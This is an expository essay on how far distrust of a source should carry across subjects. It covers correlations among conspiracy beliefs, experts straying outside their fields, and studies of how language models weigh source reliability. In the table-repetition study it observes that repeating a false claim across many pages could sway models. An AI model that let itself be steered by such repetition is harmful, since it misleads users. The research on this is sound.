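The most relevant research is on whether people who believe one conspiracy theory tend to believe others. In *Conspiracy theory and cognitive style* (2015), Dagnall, Drinkwater and colleagues described ten events to 223 volunteers and asked how true they thought the official and alternative explanations were. Belief in each of the ten conspiracy theories correlated positively with belief in every other, at between 0.23 and 0.61. The strongest correlation was between theories about the deaths of Princess Diana and Marilyn Monroe. Doubts about the Apollo 11 moon landing correlated at 0.38 to 0.51 with belief in the other nine theories, most strongly with the one about the World Trade Center.

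The researchers recruited people who were easy to reach, including students and staff at their own university. They asked about all ten events in the same format, so a habit of agreeing with questionnaire items would raise every one of these correlations.

*The psychological and political correlates of conspiracy theory beliefs* (Uscinski, Enders and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger and more representative survey, which asked 2,021 American adults about 39 theories. The survey also measured general suspicion with four questions, such as whether secret plots control much of people's lives. On average, belief in a theory correlated at 0.44 with this general suspicion. If suspicion were the only thing connecting two typical theories, belief in one would correlate with belief in the other at only about 0.2 (0.44 × 0.44). Theories whose believers overlap more than that probably share something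 else, such as a villain or a political side.

The theories also differed greatly in popularity. Only 5% of the sample thought Osama bin Laden was still alive, but 56% thought more than one person was behind the assassination of President Kennedy. Holding a belief that most people share is weak evidence about a person's judgement.

The same survey gives a small reason to doubt conspiracy believers' honesty. People who believed a given conspiracy theory were more likely to admit sharing political information online that they suspected was false, with an average correlation of 0.27.

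Some people even believe theories that contradict each other. Dagnall and colleagues describe an earlier study in which the participants most inclined to think that Princess Diana had faked her death were also more inclined to think she was murdered. The researchers attributed this to a broader belief that the authorities deceive the public, which fits both theories.

Politics can cancel out the effect of general suspicion. *Denialist vs. warmist climate change conspiracy beliefs* (de Gourville, Douglas and Sutton, 2025) compared "denialist" theories, which hold that scientists and politicians exaggerate climate change for gain, with "warmist" theories, which hold that oil companies and their allies hide how serious it is. The general conspiracy beliefs in the table concerned other subjects, including the moon landings.

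| Participants | Denialist with warmist beliefs | Denialist with general conspiracy beliefs | Warmist with general conspiracy beliefs | General conspiracy beliefs with denying human-caused climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 228 Americans | −0.12 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 300 Americans | −0.03 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 299 British students | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| 403 Americans | −0.05 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

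In the three American samples, the link between denialist and warmist beliefs was too weak to distinguish from zero. Suspicious people were more likely to hold either belief, but conservatives leaned towards denialist beliefs and liberals towards warmist ones. The British students may have differed because they answered closely matched questions about the two sides, or because their politics were less settled.

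Warmist conspiracy beliefs are also partly true, since oil companies did pay for campaigns that cast doubt on climate science. In all four samples, people who held these beliefs were less likely than others to deny that humans are changing the climate. An assistant that treated every conspiracy belief as a sign of poor judgement would trust these people less because of a belief associated with accepting the science.

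### What a correlation of 0.4 says about one person

Suppose belief in two theories correlates at 0.4, and the strength of each belief follows a bell curve. Someone whose belief in the first theory is two standard deviations above average, roughly the top 2%, should on average be 0.8 standard deviations above average in believing the second. The first belief accounts for only 16% of the variation in the second (0.4 squared).

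Among the 10% of people who believe the first theory most strongly, about 27% are also in the top 10% for belief in the second, compared with 8% of everyone else. Strong believers in one theory are more than three times as likely as other people to believe strongly in the other, but nearly three-quarters of them don't. The formula used earlier for two tests of cheating would give 46% instead of 27%, but it applies to correlations between yes-or-no results, and these studies mostly measured degrees of belief. The 27% and 8% figures are rough because they assume that answers follow a bell curve, while real answers cluster towards disbelief.

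If an assistant knew only that the electrician denied the moon landings, it could reasonably think it more likely that he also holds odd views about the World Trade Center. But if it assumed that he strongly believed them, it would probably be wrong.

### Other unfounded beliefs, and ordinary facts

People who believe conspiracy theories also tend to believe in the paranormal. In two of their samples, de Gourville and colleagues found that "magical ideation", which includes thinking that one could learn to read minds, correlated at 0.51 and 0.55 with general conspiracy beliefs. *Contemporary trends in psychological research on conspiracy beliefs* (Pilch, Turska-Kawa and colleagues, 2023) reviews 274 articles and reports support for a broader pattern, in which people who accept one kind of unfounded claim tend to accept others, including paranormal claims and misconceptions about science.

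Pilch and colleagues also report that people who think more analytically tend to believe fewer conspiracy theories. This is consistent with a general weakness in reasoning, but the subject of a belief matters too. In a Venezuelan study they describe, people who believed other conspiracy theories were more likely to believe one about COVID-19 only if it suited their sympathies in international politics.

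None of this research measures how accurate conspiracy believers are about ordinary things. The questionnaires cover famous claims, most of them false, and a person can get all of them wrong and still know how to wire a house. The closest evidence is in the last column of the table, which compares conspiracy beliefs with errors about the established science of climate change. Those correlations are only 0.21 to 0.30, and they disappeared once the researchers took account of politics and of conspiracy beliefs about the climate itself. Climate change is also politically disputed, unlike ordinary subjects such as overheating outlets.

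To measure the carry-over that matters here, researchers could ask several hundred electricians about the moon landings and then test them on wiring. If a proportion *p* of them denied the landings, then

*gap between deniers' and others' average scores = correlation × standard deviation of the scores / √(p(1 − p))*

where the correlation is between denial and test scores, ignoring its sign. If 10% denied the landings, the standard deviation was 8 percentage points and the correlation was 0.2, deniers would score about 5 points lower on average. An assistant could use that gap directly as the penalty for a moon page.

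The true gap might well be smaller. Licensed electricians have passed an examination, so their knowledge of wiring varies less than the general public's. They also learn of some of their mistakes when customers call them back, whereas being wrong about the moon has no consequences for them. But someone who thinks the authorities lie about space flight may also distrust the electrical code, which would be a good reason to doubt him when he tells a customer to ignore it. His distrust is a poor reason to doubt his warning about aluminium wiring, since he agrees with a federal agency there, although a general readiness to believe in hidden dangers could also have led him to that warning.

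### Using settled questions to choose dissenters

Some people who reject a common view have thought carefully and found a mistake, while others reject whatever most people believe. In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed telling them apart by surveying roughly 10,000 educated people on a long list of unpopular views. The list would include "anchors", which he thought were certainly right. He would then see what the people who got the anchors right thought about the open questions.

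Yudkowsky suggested three anchors. The first was that there is no God. The second was the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. The third was that the philosophical "zombie" argument fails, which he thought certain. That argument uses imaginary beings that are physically identical to humans but have no consciousness to argue that consciousness is something beyond the physical world. He said that if people who agreed with him on all three were unusually likely to believe in cold fusion, he would look into it more seriously.

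The method depends on the pollster having the right answers to the anchors. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 dissenters are careful and get 80% of such questions right, while the other 800 get 50% right. About 102 careful dissenters and 100 of the others will get all three anchors right, so the careful ones make up 51% of those who pass, compared with 20% at the start. But if the pollster has the wrong answer to one anchor, only about 26 careful dissenters will match his answers, while the number of others who match stays at 100. The careful ones are then about 20% of those who pass, the same share as at the start.

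This doubt applies to Yudkowsky's anchors, because physicists and philosophers still disagree about them. One commenter, who had spent years studying interpretations of quantum theory, objected that Yudkowsky had treated many-worlds and one older view as the only choices. Even *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality*, a blog post that defends Yudkowsky against several criticisms, calls the criticism about quantum mechanics potentially the strongest.

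Other commenters pointed out that an unpopular view can be the normal one among a person's friends or colleagues. In that case, we might learn only which group someone belongs to from three correct anchors. And once people know which answers are treated as signs of good judgement, they can give those answers without having worked them out.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that his anchors were more like one another than like a question about diet, and that adding more varied anchors would make it more likely that one was wrong. He had never heard of anyone carrying out such a survey, and he thought examining the arguments was better when possible.

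An assistant could still use a version with less controversial anchors. It might compare health writers by how they answered questions that large trials later settled, then use their records to decide which of them to take seriously on a question still awaiting a trial. The anchors and the open question would then be in the same domain, where good or poor judgement is more likely to carry over.

### Old forecasts and a present warning

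In 2022 the researcher Ben Garfinkel made a similar argument about Yudkowsky's own record. Yudkowsky was one of the first people to argue that advanced AI might kill everyone, and by then he considered this almost certain. Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argued that people should not defer to Yudkowsky on the size of the risk more than to any other intelligent person who had thought about it for a long time.

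Garfinkel's clearest examples are two forecasts. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology capable of destroying the planet would arrive by 2010. In 2001 his institute expected to build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel also cites opinions that he admits are more disputable. In a 2008 debate, for instance, Yudkowsky thought a small team might make the decisive advance with very little computing power, but progress since then has required enormous amounts.

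Garfinkel thinks these examples show a tendency to hold dramatic views with too much confidence. His argument therefore depends on a shared cause, for which there is a much stronger case here than with the moon and the wiring. The same person made the nanotechnology and AI forecasts, and both were predictions that a new technology would soon kill everyone.

Critics replied that Yudkowsky was very young in 1999, and that he has since told readers to disregard what he wrote before 2002. Garfinkel's supporters answered that disowning a forecast doesn't remove it from a track record. Both points are fair. A forecaster who understands why he failed is less likely to repeat the mistake, but a disclaimer doesn't show that he understands it. The critics also noted that the 2001 forecast was presented as only a guess, and that several of the supposed errors remain open questions on which they agree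 with Yudkowsky.

Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and said that a fuller survey would look better for Yudkowsky. Failures that a critic went looking for are much weaker evidence than failures found by checking at random. Garfinkel's procedure was somewhere in between. He later explained that he had looked for the beliefs that seemed to guide each stage of Yudkowsky's career, but could not be sure that his selection was representative.

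Another reply was that people who make no bold claims have no embarrassing record, so comparing records rewards caution. On this view, readers should take seriously the ideas of someone who finds important ones early, even if he is overconfident, but discount his probabilities. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was an unusually original thinker, but thought this had little bearing on whether the risk was 5% or 99%. He also conceded that he had not properly weighed the old failures against Yudkowsky's long experience with the subject.

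An assistant can act on both positions. If a user asks which arguments about AI risk to read, Yudkowsky's early contributions count in his favour. If the user asks how likely extinction is, the assistant should give his estimate less weight than his confidence suggests and compare it with other people's estimates.

### Experts outside their fields

The electrician has no training in the subject of his moon page. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) calls experts trespassers when they pass judgement in a field where they lack competence. He thinks expertise requires both enough of a field's evidence and the skill to interpret it, and a trespasser may lack either or both. In his view, it is usually fine to ask questions about another field but a mistake to hold confident opinions about it.

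Ballantyne considers three excuses that trespassers might offer. They may say that the other field has no relevant evidence. This is reasonable for a scientist who dismisses astrology, but it is usually hard for an outsider to know. They may say that evidence from their own field settles the matter, but then they need to explain why informed people are still arguing about it. Or they may say that their skills carry over to the other field.

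Psychologists have studied transfer, the carrying over of skills from one task to another, for more than a century. In a 1941 experiment that Ballantyne describes, boys shot BB guns at an underwater target. Those who had first heard an explanation of how water bends light needed fewer shots to hit the target after the experimenters changed its depth. A general principle can therefore help with a new task, at least when that task closely resembles the old one. Ballantyne concludes from later research that transfer between fields often faces obstacles, and that people who fail at it may believe they have succeeded.

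Levy and Varley are more lenient in *Mind the guardrails*, arguing that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they say a justified trespasser must also know when and to whom to defer, and must take the field's existing debate very seriously.

If skills rarely transfer between fields, a lack of skill rarely does either, so an error outside a source's field is weaker evidence against him than an error inside it. Overconfidence may carry over more easily. Ballantyne says that trespassers, experts who pass judgement outside their field, often appear dogmatic or arrogant, and an electrician who won't listen to experts on space flight might not listen to a fire investigator either. A hearer could learn more from how he responds to corrections about wiring than from the page about the moon.

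### Pauling, Mullis and Duesberg

Linus Pauling is Ballantyne's leading example. Pauling explained how atoms bond to form molecules, and in 1951 he and his colleagues described the alpha helix, one of the basic structures of proteins. Two years later he wrongly proposed that DNA has three strands. He then campaigned against nuclear weapons tests, warning that their fallout would damage people's health. He was broadly right, although the subject was well outside chemistry. From 1970 he promoted large doses of vitamin C, first for colds and later for cancer. Trials found no benefit against cancer, and regular vitamin C shortened colds only slightly. Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science, while vitamin manufacturers funded his campaign. In the 1980s he refused to accept the discovery of quasicrystals, although crystal structure was one of his specialities.

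In 1983, Kary Mullis invented the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which makes millions of copies of a chosen stretch of DNA. It earned him a share of the 1993 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He later denied that HIV causes AIDS, doubted that humans were warming the climate and defended astrology. These views did not make PCR any less reliable, and other laboratories had tested it for themselves. Doctors now use it to measure the amount of HIV in patients' blood.

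Peter Duesberg's case fits the idea of trespassing less well, because he was wrong about the kind of virus he knew best. In 1970 he helped identify the first known cancer gene in a retrovirus. In 1987 he began to argue that HIV, also a retrovirus, was harmless, and he blamed AIDS mainly on drugs. His error had terrible consequences. In 2000 he sat on a panel that advised the president of South Africa, whose government delayed giving patients effective treatment. He also argued that cancer starts with abnormal numbers of chromosomes. Few biologists accept his whole theory, but many now think such abnormalities play an important part in the disease.

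An assistant that trusted sources only within their fields would have rejected Pauling's warning about fallout and accepted Duesberg's claim about HIV. It would have done better to ask what other experts had found when they checked each claim.

The order of events also limits what these cases can show. All three men were famous for being right before they were notorious for being wrong, so their cases show that success doesn't guarantee good judgement elsewhere. The electrician's case raises the opposite question of how far to trust someone after a failure. Pauling's fallout warning did come after his mistake about DNA, but people who begin with a serious failure seldom become famous enough for anyone to record what they later got right.

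Well-known cases of experts who became quacks in another field also can't show how often this happens. *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a blog post critical of Ballantyne, points out that he starts with such cases. More than 600 people have won Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry or medicine. If 5% of all scientists held some belief as strange as Mullis's, about 30 of those laureates would too, even if great scientists were no more prone to such beliefs than other scientists. To find a rate, researchers would have to choose scientists without knowing their opinions, check their claims on two subjects, and count how many were wrong on both, on one and on neither. The cases aren't independent either, since Mullis wrote the foreword to Duesberg's 1996 book about AIDS.

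### Forecasting skill

Forecasts are easier to score than scientific careers because each one eventually proves right or wrong. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades. The experts were hardly more accurate on their own specialities than on other subjects. Their way of thinking mattered more, and those who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on several. This suggests part of good judgement is general, at least within world affairs.

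Later work supports the same conclusion. In a US government-sponsored forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015, Tetlock and his colleagues called the most accurate 2% or so of their volunteers each year "superforecasters". About 70% of them kept that status the following year, far more than would be expected by chance. The questions covered subjects ranging from elections and wars to currencies and epidemics.

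Even so, these results don't show how well skill carries over to a very different subject. Nearly all the questions concerned world events, and people could research them at home before answering. Someone who does well may simply spend more time on every question. An electrician judging a hot outlet relies on training and on what he has seen in other houses. How often his past diagnoses were correct would be far better evidence of whether he is right about the outlet than his skill at predicting elections.

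## Whether language models give more weight to more reliable sources

An electrician's record of past diagnoses helps an assistant only if the assistant gives more weight to sources with better records. Researchers have tested in several ways whether language models do this. Some tests found strong, consistent preferences between sources, but one large test found almost no response to reliability.

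### One outlet against the model's own answer

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, call that large test Learn2Discern. They asked a model for a number, such as the percentage of Americans who thought of God as a judge in 1973. Then they told it that a named news outlet had given a figure, and asked the question again. The figure was the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3, so about four in five figures were false, whichever outlet they named.

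The questions came from trivia collections, real search queries, a long-running survey of American opinion and World Bank country statistics. The 132 outlets ranged from obscure to very popular, and half had high reliability ratings. Each rating combined scores from several organisations that assess news sites.

The main measure, source discernment, is a correlation between rankings:

*source discernment = rank correlation between |second answer − first answer| and the outlet's reliability rating*

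A model that ignored the outlet's name would score about 0, and the maximum is 1. A second measure, truth discernment, replaces the reliability rating with the improvement that the outlet's figure offered:

*improvement = |first answer − truth| − |outlet's figure − truth|*

A model does well on truth discernment if it changes its answer most when the outlet's figure is closer to the truth than its own was. The researchers ran about 670,000 trials on 13 models:

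| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Kept a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.03 | −0.04 | 58% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.03 | 0.00 | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.04 | 0.05 | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 83% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.03 | 0.13 | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | −0.25 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.04 | −0.07 | 71% |
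| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.09 | 78% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.03 | 0.05 | 73% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.03 | 0.16 | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.02 | −0.01 | 54% |

The source discernment scores are tiny, but too consistent to be chance. GPT-5 was the best model at recognising a helpful number and at keeping a correct answer, but it responded to the source's reliability only about half as much as the older GPT-4o. Newer and larger models were generally better at judging the number, but no better at judging who had supplied it.

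Models also responded more to an outlet's popularity than to its reliability. Overall, the size of the change correlated at 0.07 with popularity and 0.03 with reliability. The researchers suspect that models learned to use popularity as a stand-in for trustworthiness.

A low score could mean that models misjudge outlets, or that they judge them well but don't use that judgement. To separate the two, Ashkinaze and colleagues used a version of the second question in which they asked the model to rate the outlet from 0 to 1 and told it to change its answer more for reliable outlets. The models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with the outside ratings, so they had a fair idea of which outlets were reliable. The size of their changes correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, but at only 0.089 with the outside ones. The models therefore misjudged outlets to some extent, and acted only loosely on their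 own ratings even when told to use them.

The 0.46 may also be too high. The models rated each outlet after reading its figure, so they may have rated some outlets lower because their figures seemed implausible. That would be the double counting Fricker warned against.

A model might reasonably ignore the outlet's name, because it has only the user's word that the outlet gave the figure. The researchers tested this possibility with GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini. In one version they told the model that it had searched the web and verified the outlet's statement, and in another they presented the statement as a search result. Neither version significantly changed source discernment.

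### Whether a low score is a mistake

An outlet's general rating may be a weak predictor of whether it reports a World Bank statistic correctly. A site rated low for slanting its political stories could still copy Angola's pupil-teacher ratio correctly from a table. If general ratings were unrelated to accuracy about statistics, the right score on those questions would be zero. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that credibility can depend on the claim, and point out that Drugs.com is a better source on drugs than on films. They used only news outlets because those cover many topics, and they say that nobody has rated outlets by type of claim on a large scale.

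The outlet also shouldn't matter much when a model can already answer the question correctly. For example, a model that gives the right number of counties in New York State should keep its answer no matter which source disagrees. In 28% of all trials, the models started with a correct answer and kept it, so those trials don't show how the models weigh sources.

The measure can hide a real effect because it records changes in each question's own units, and one question may have an answer of 12 while another has an answer of 12 billion. Suppose a model always changed its answer twice as much for a reliable outlet as for an unreliable one, but the typical size of its changes varied about a hundredfold between questions. It would score only about 0.07, because the differences between questions would be much larger than the difference between outlets.

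The other measure avoids this problem by comparing pairs of trials on the same question in which the outlet's figure was wrong by the same factor. Models changed their answers more for the more reliable outlet 51% or 52% of the time, where 50% is chance. However, this measure counts ties as half, which pulls the result towards 50%, and models left their answers unchanged in nearly half of all trials. A result of 52% would mean that models favoured the more reliable outlet in 54% of the untied pairs if half of all pairs were ties, or in 70% if nine-tenths were.

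A score of 0.03 is therefore not clear evidence of error. The greater response to popularity is harder to defend, though a large outlet may well employ people who check figures. In a survey for the same study, 96% of 144 American chatbot users agreed that a chatbot should change its answer more for a more reliable source. Their agreement with this general principle doesn't show which outlets they consider reliable on which subjects.

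### Invented sources that contradict each other

Schuster and colleagues avoided the question of real outlets' reputations by inventing both the facts and the sources. Each question was about a fictional person, building, event or similar thing, and two tables gave equally plausible but different answers. The researchers compared the probability that a model gave to one answer with and without the sources' names:

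*source preference = P(answer A, sources named) − P(answer A, no sources named)*

The experiment used 7,440 pairs of tables, each shown in both orders. The preference for governments and newspapers over individuals and social media appeared in 11 of the 13 models. All 13 favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. So models use information about a source, at least when they have no other basis for choosing.

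To study how repetition can reverse this preference, the researchers set a table from a government agency against a conflicting social media claim, which they presented in three ways:

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift in source preference |
|---|---|
| Two tables from two different users | 34 points |
| Two tables from the same user | 30 points |
| One table naming both users | 6 points |

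The models responded almost as strongly to a second copy of one user's claim as to a second user making the claim, though only the second user could add new evidence. Adding a second user had little effect if the text of the claim appeared only once. Anyone who can publish a false claim on many pages could exploit this.

When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", nine of the 13 models gave it a probability below 13%, even though the sources' names were the only basis in the tables for choosing an answer.

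This experiment can't show whether the models' ranking is good, because none of the facts are true. Schuster and colleagues also expect a source's expertise to change the ranking on some topics. In a 1951 study they cite, Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, though Oppenheimer was an individual and *Pravda* an institution.

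### Named journals, newspapers and shops

Models' preferences among real sources depend on the subject. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Phi-4 and small versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Each model was given two items with the same meaning, attributed to different sources, and asked to choose the better one. Models chose the item from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the papers were about medicine, but only 19% of the time when they were about computer vision. They chose the electronics chain Best Buy for 97% of electronics and 51% of groceries. The effect was weaker for news outlets, perhaps because most cover many subjects.

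This looks like trust that depends on the subject, which is what an assistant needs in the electrician's case. But the models may only be associating a journal with its field. The experiment doesn't show that they would trust a source less on one subject after it had failed on another.

The same researchers also tested models on real news about 3,855 events. For each event, a model chose between articles from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models chose, although the text stayed the same. Models chose a right-leaning article more often when it carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any source made little difference.

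The way a source was named also caused mistakes. GPT-4.1 nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% under its X handle. If a model can't connect an outlet with its account, it may also accept an impostor with a similar name.

*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, October 2026), a follow-up study, extended the test to live web search. The researchers gave 4,822 requests for products, hotels and academic papers to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek v4 Flash. They compared items that met the same requirements, and moved each item through every position in the list so that its position couldn't explain the choice. All 12 models preferred Walmart to the average shopping site, and ten preferred Booking.com to the average accommodation site.

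The researchers then compared pairs of items in which only one met a requirement. When a model chose only one of the two, it chose the worse item 68% of the time in the median case if that item came from a site it favoured and the better one came from a site it avoided. Models chose the worse item 2% of the time when the sites were reversed, and 19% of the time when both sites were neutral.

Part of this preference may be reasonable. If a listing leaves out the price, the name of a cheap shop suggests that the price is low. Song and colleagues found that when both listings gave the same price, five models chose the favoured shop's product 3 to 28 percentage points less often. But the preference persisted in most of them. Qwen3.5 27B still chose the favoured shop's product more than 90% of the time, although both products met the same requirements.

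### Statistics that cannot be right

A source can also gain influence by sounding careful. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed models a workplace conversation in which four sources gave different estimates of the same quantity. One source disagreed with the others, and the researchers varied how it supported its figure. They measured its influence as

*weight = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (dissenter's figure − average of the other sources)*

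so that 0 means the model followed the others and 1 means it followed the dissenter.

In some trials, the dissenter described a sensible method but reported statistics that the method couldn't produce. One example was a survey of 2,400 customers that found 75% had stayed with a company, with a 95% confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide. The correct interval for that sample size is about 3.5 points wide. When asked to review the statistics in this claim by itself, each of the six models identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time.

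In the four-source conversation, the same kind of error hardly reduced the dissenter's influence. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the dissenter a weight of 0.67 when the statistics were impossible and 0.68 when they were valid. GPT-5.4 gave weights of 0.48 and 0.58. Compared with a description of the method with no statistics, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones did, on average.

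Some models noticed the problem and used the figure anyway. In one case, the other sources put customer retention at about 82%, and the dissenting source put it at 49% with an impossibly narrow interval. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious in its written reasoning but still estimated 52% to 55%, more than four-fifths of the way from 82% to 49%.

The contrast between isolated claims and claims in conversation is a little less striking than it seems, because only the isolated claims came with a request for a statistical review, and under that request the models also criticised every valid claim they saw. The models also missed some errors in isolated claims. They missed an impossible p-value in a marketing example at least 77% of the time, so a failure to discount that example in conversation may only show that they couldn't detect the error.

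Describing a technical-sounding method that made no sense for the subject gave the dissenter little more influence than giving no method at all. The models therefore distinguished methods that suited the subject from those that didn't, but they didn't check the numbers against the method. A person reading an electrician's report could make the same mistake by trusting a measurement because it has three decimal places.

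### Encyclopedias and fan fiction

In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) made the difference in reliability between sources as plain as possible. They had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources such as *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the *New York Times*, Reddit, fan fiction and an unattributed conspiracy tract. Each document had a web address, except the tract, which was labeled "Unknown". In the prompts, they told models to ignore untrustworthy sources.

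The researchers set three tasks. In the first, a model had only an untrustworthy source for the answer and was supposed to decline to answer. In the second, a reliable and an unreliable source gave different answers. In the third, the model wrote a summary from both kinds and was supposed to leave out whatever came only from the unreliable one. The error rates varied with the sources:

| Task | GPT-4o | o4-mini | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
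|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer from a bad source | 99–100% | 96–100% | 99–100% | 37–71% |
| Choose between contradictory sources | 10–34% | 1–7% | 1–28% | 3–29% |
| Keep a bad source out of a summary | 20–79% | 24–79% | 41–87% | 5–67% |

OpenAI's o3 nearly always picked an encyclopedia over fan fiction when the two disagreed, but it almost never refused to quote fan fiction when it had no other source. Error rates on summaries were highest with Reddit posts. These may contain some truth, so using one is a less obvious mistake than using a short story.

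All the models could identify the better sources when asked directly. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro noted in its reasoning that fan fiction wasn't a factual source, but its summary still included a grant programme that appeared only in the story. Ahdritz and Kleiman describe this as a gap between how models describe sources and how they use them, which fits the split that Learn2Discern found.

The researchers also tested models on real news articles with contradictory details inserted, where the reliable and unreliable versions were written in similar styles. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate was 24%, compared with an average of 9% on the artificial documents. Its success on the artificial documents may therefore have come partly from recognising a style of writing rather than weighing the source.

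### Why the results differ

The studies' findings conflict less than their headline results suggest. A model can have strong preferences between sources and still show little source discernment if it prefers popular sources to reliable ones. The studies of invented sources, shops and news articles tested whether a model's preferences were consistent, but had no independent measure of which source was more accurate. Learn2Discern compared the models' behaviour with outside ratings of reliability.

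The tasks also differed in how much the model had to go on besides the source's name. In the contradictory tables, the two answers were equally plausible and the model had no other information about them, so the name could decide between them. In Learn2Discern, the model also had its own answer, and a figure three times too large was implausible regardless of its source. A person would probably pay less attention to the source in that case too.

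The range of sources also matters, because it is easier to tell an encyclopedia from fan fiction than to tell two news sites apart. Models also saw the encyclopedia and the story side by side, whereas Learn2Discern named one outlet at a time, so a model had to remember how reliable that outlet was and work out how much to adjust its judgment. The SMeL Test's worst results also came from the task with a single relevant source, where the easiest response was to copy the only answer available.

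These studies tested reputations that models had picked up in training, or general assumptions about kinds of source. None of them gave a source a record of checked claims on a subject. An assistant that has just read an electrician's page about the moon has a different task, because it must work out what a specific failure means for a new claim.

Another limitation is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models than the ones in these experiments. The newest models tested were GPT-5 in Learn2Discern, and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the SMeL Test. The October 2026 search study tested the most recent of these models, and they still chose items partly by source. In that study, newer Qwen and Llama models had stronger source preferences than older ones. In the SMeL Test, models that reason before answering did better at choosing between contradictory sources, so some kinds of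 progress may help more than others.

### Assistants in use

The products people use also include a search engine, which determines what the model reads. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) tested four assistants in the second half of 2025 on 100 claims that fact-checkers had examined. The claims covered health, climate change, American politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues. They used each assistant's ordinary web interface and asked some questions as a sceptic checking the claim and others as someone who already believed it. They rated the cited sites mainly with Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets.

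| Assistant | Citations to credible sites | Citations to non-credible sites | Conversations citing disinformation | Average citations per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with GPT-4o | 75% | 2.3% | 14% | 14 |
| ChatGPT with GPT-5 | 71% | 2.0% | 15% | 20 |
| Perplexity | 86% | 0.7% | 3.5% | 6 |
| Qwen Chat | 80% | 1.1% | 4% | 8 |

Non-credible sites were a small share of citations, but ChatGPT cited so many pages that about one conversation in seven included disinformation. On the war in Ukraine, which was among the worst topics, the four assistants together cited disinformation sources about 130 times, and roughly three-quarters of these were Russian propaganda outlets. GPT-4o cited non-credible sites slightly more often for users who already believed the claim (2.7%) than for sceptics (1.8%).

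An assistant may cite a propaganda page to refute it, so a citation doesn't show that the assistant believed the page. The researchers therefore broke each answer into factual statements and used another model to check whether the cited pages supported them. Non-credible pages supported 0.1% to 1.4% of the statements on average. Qwen Chat rarely used such pages, but when it did, they supported about 60% of the statements in its answer.

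GPT-5 cited more credible sources in the 58 of 600 conversations where it switched to its slower "thinking" mode. Credible citations rose from 70% to 86%, and non-credible ones fell from 2.2% to 0.4%. Because the model itself determined when to switch, Vykopal and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from thinking and how much from the questions that triggered it.

A more recent test measured whether assistants reached the right conclusion. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes an experiment that NPR, the American broadcaster, ran in July 2026 with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025. For each story, they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. They put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and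 Claude, with web access.

On average, the chatbots debunked the false story roughly three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had actually shelled, all six rejected the premise. The chatbots left a false story unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than both, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of the stories for which it produced a summary.

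NPR names the products but not the model versions behind them, so its test is hard to compare with the laboratory studies. The test also couldn't distinguish good judgement of sources from luck in finding a fact-check. A researcher NPR interviewed had found that AI tools make more mistakes when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce, as the experiment on repeated tables would suggest.

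The answers showed both good and bad source judgement. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, but the story came from a video impersonating the magazine. Giving more weight to reputable names would have made this mistake worse.

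## How far people and language models extend distrust

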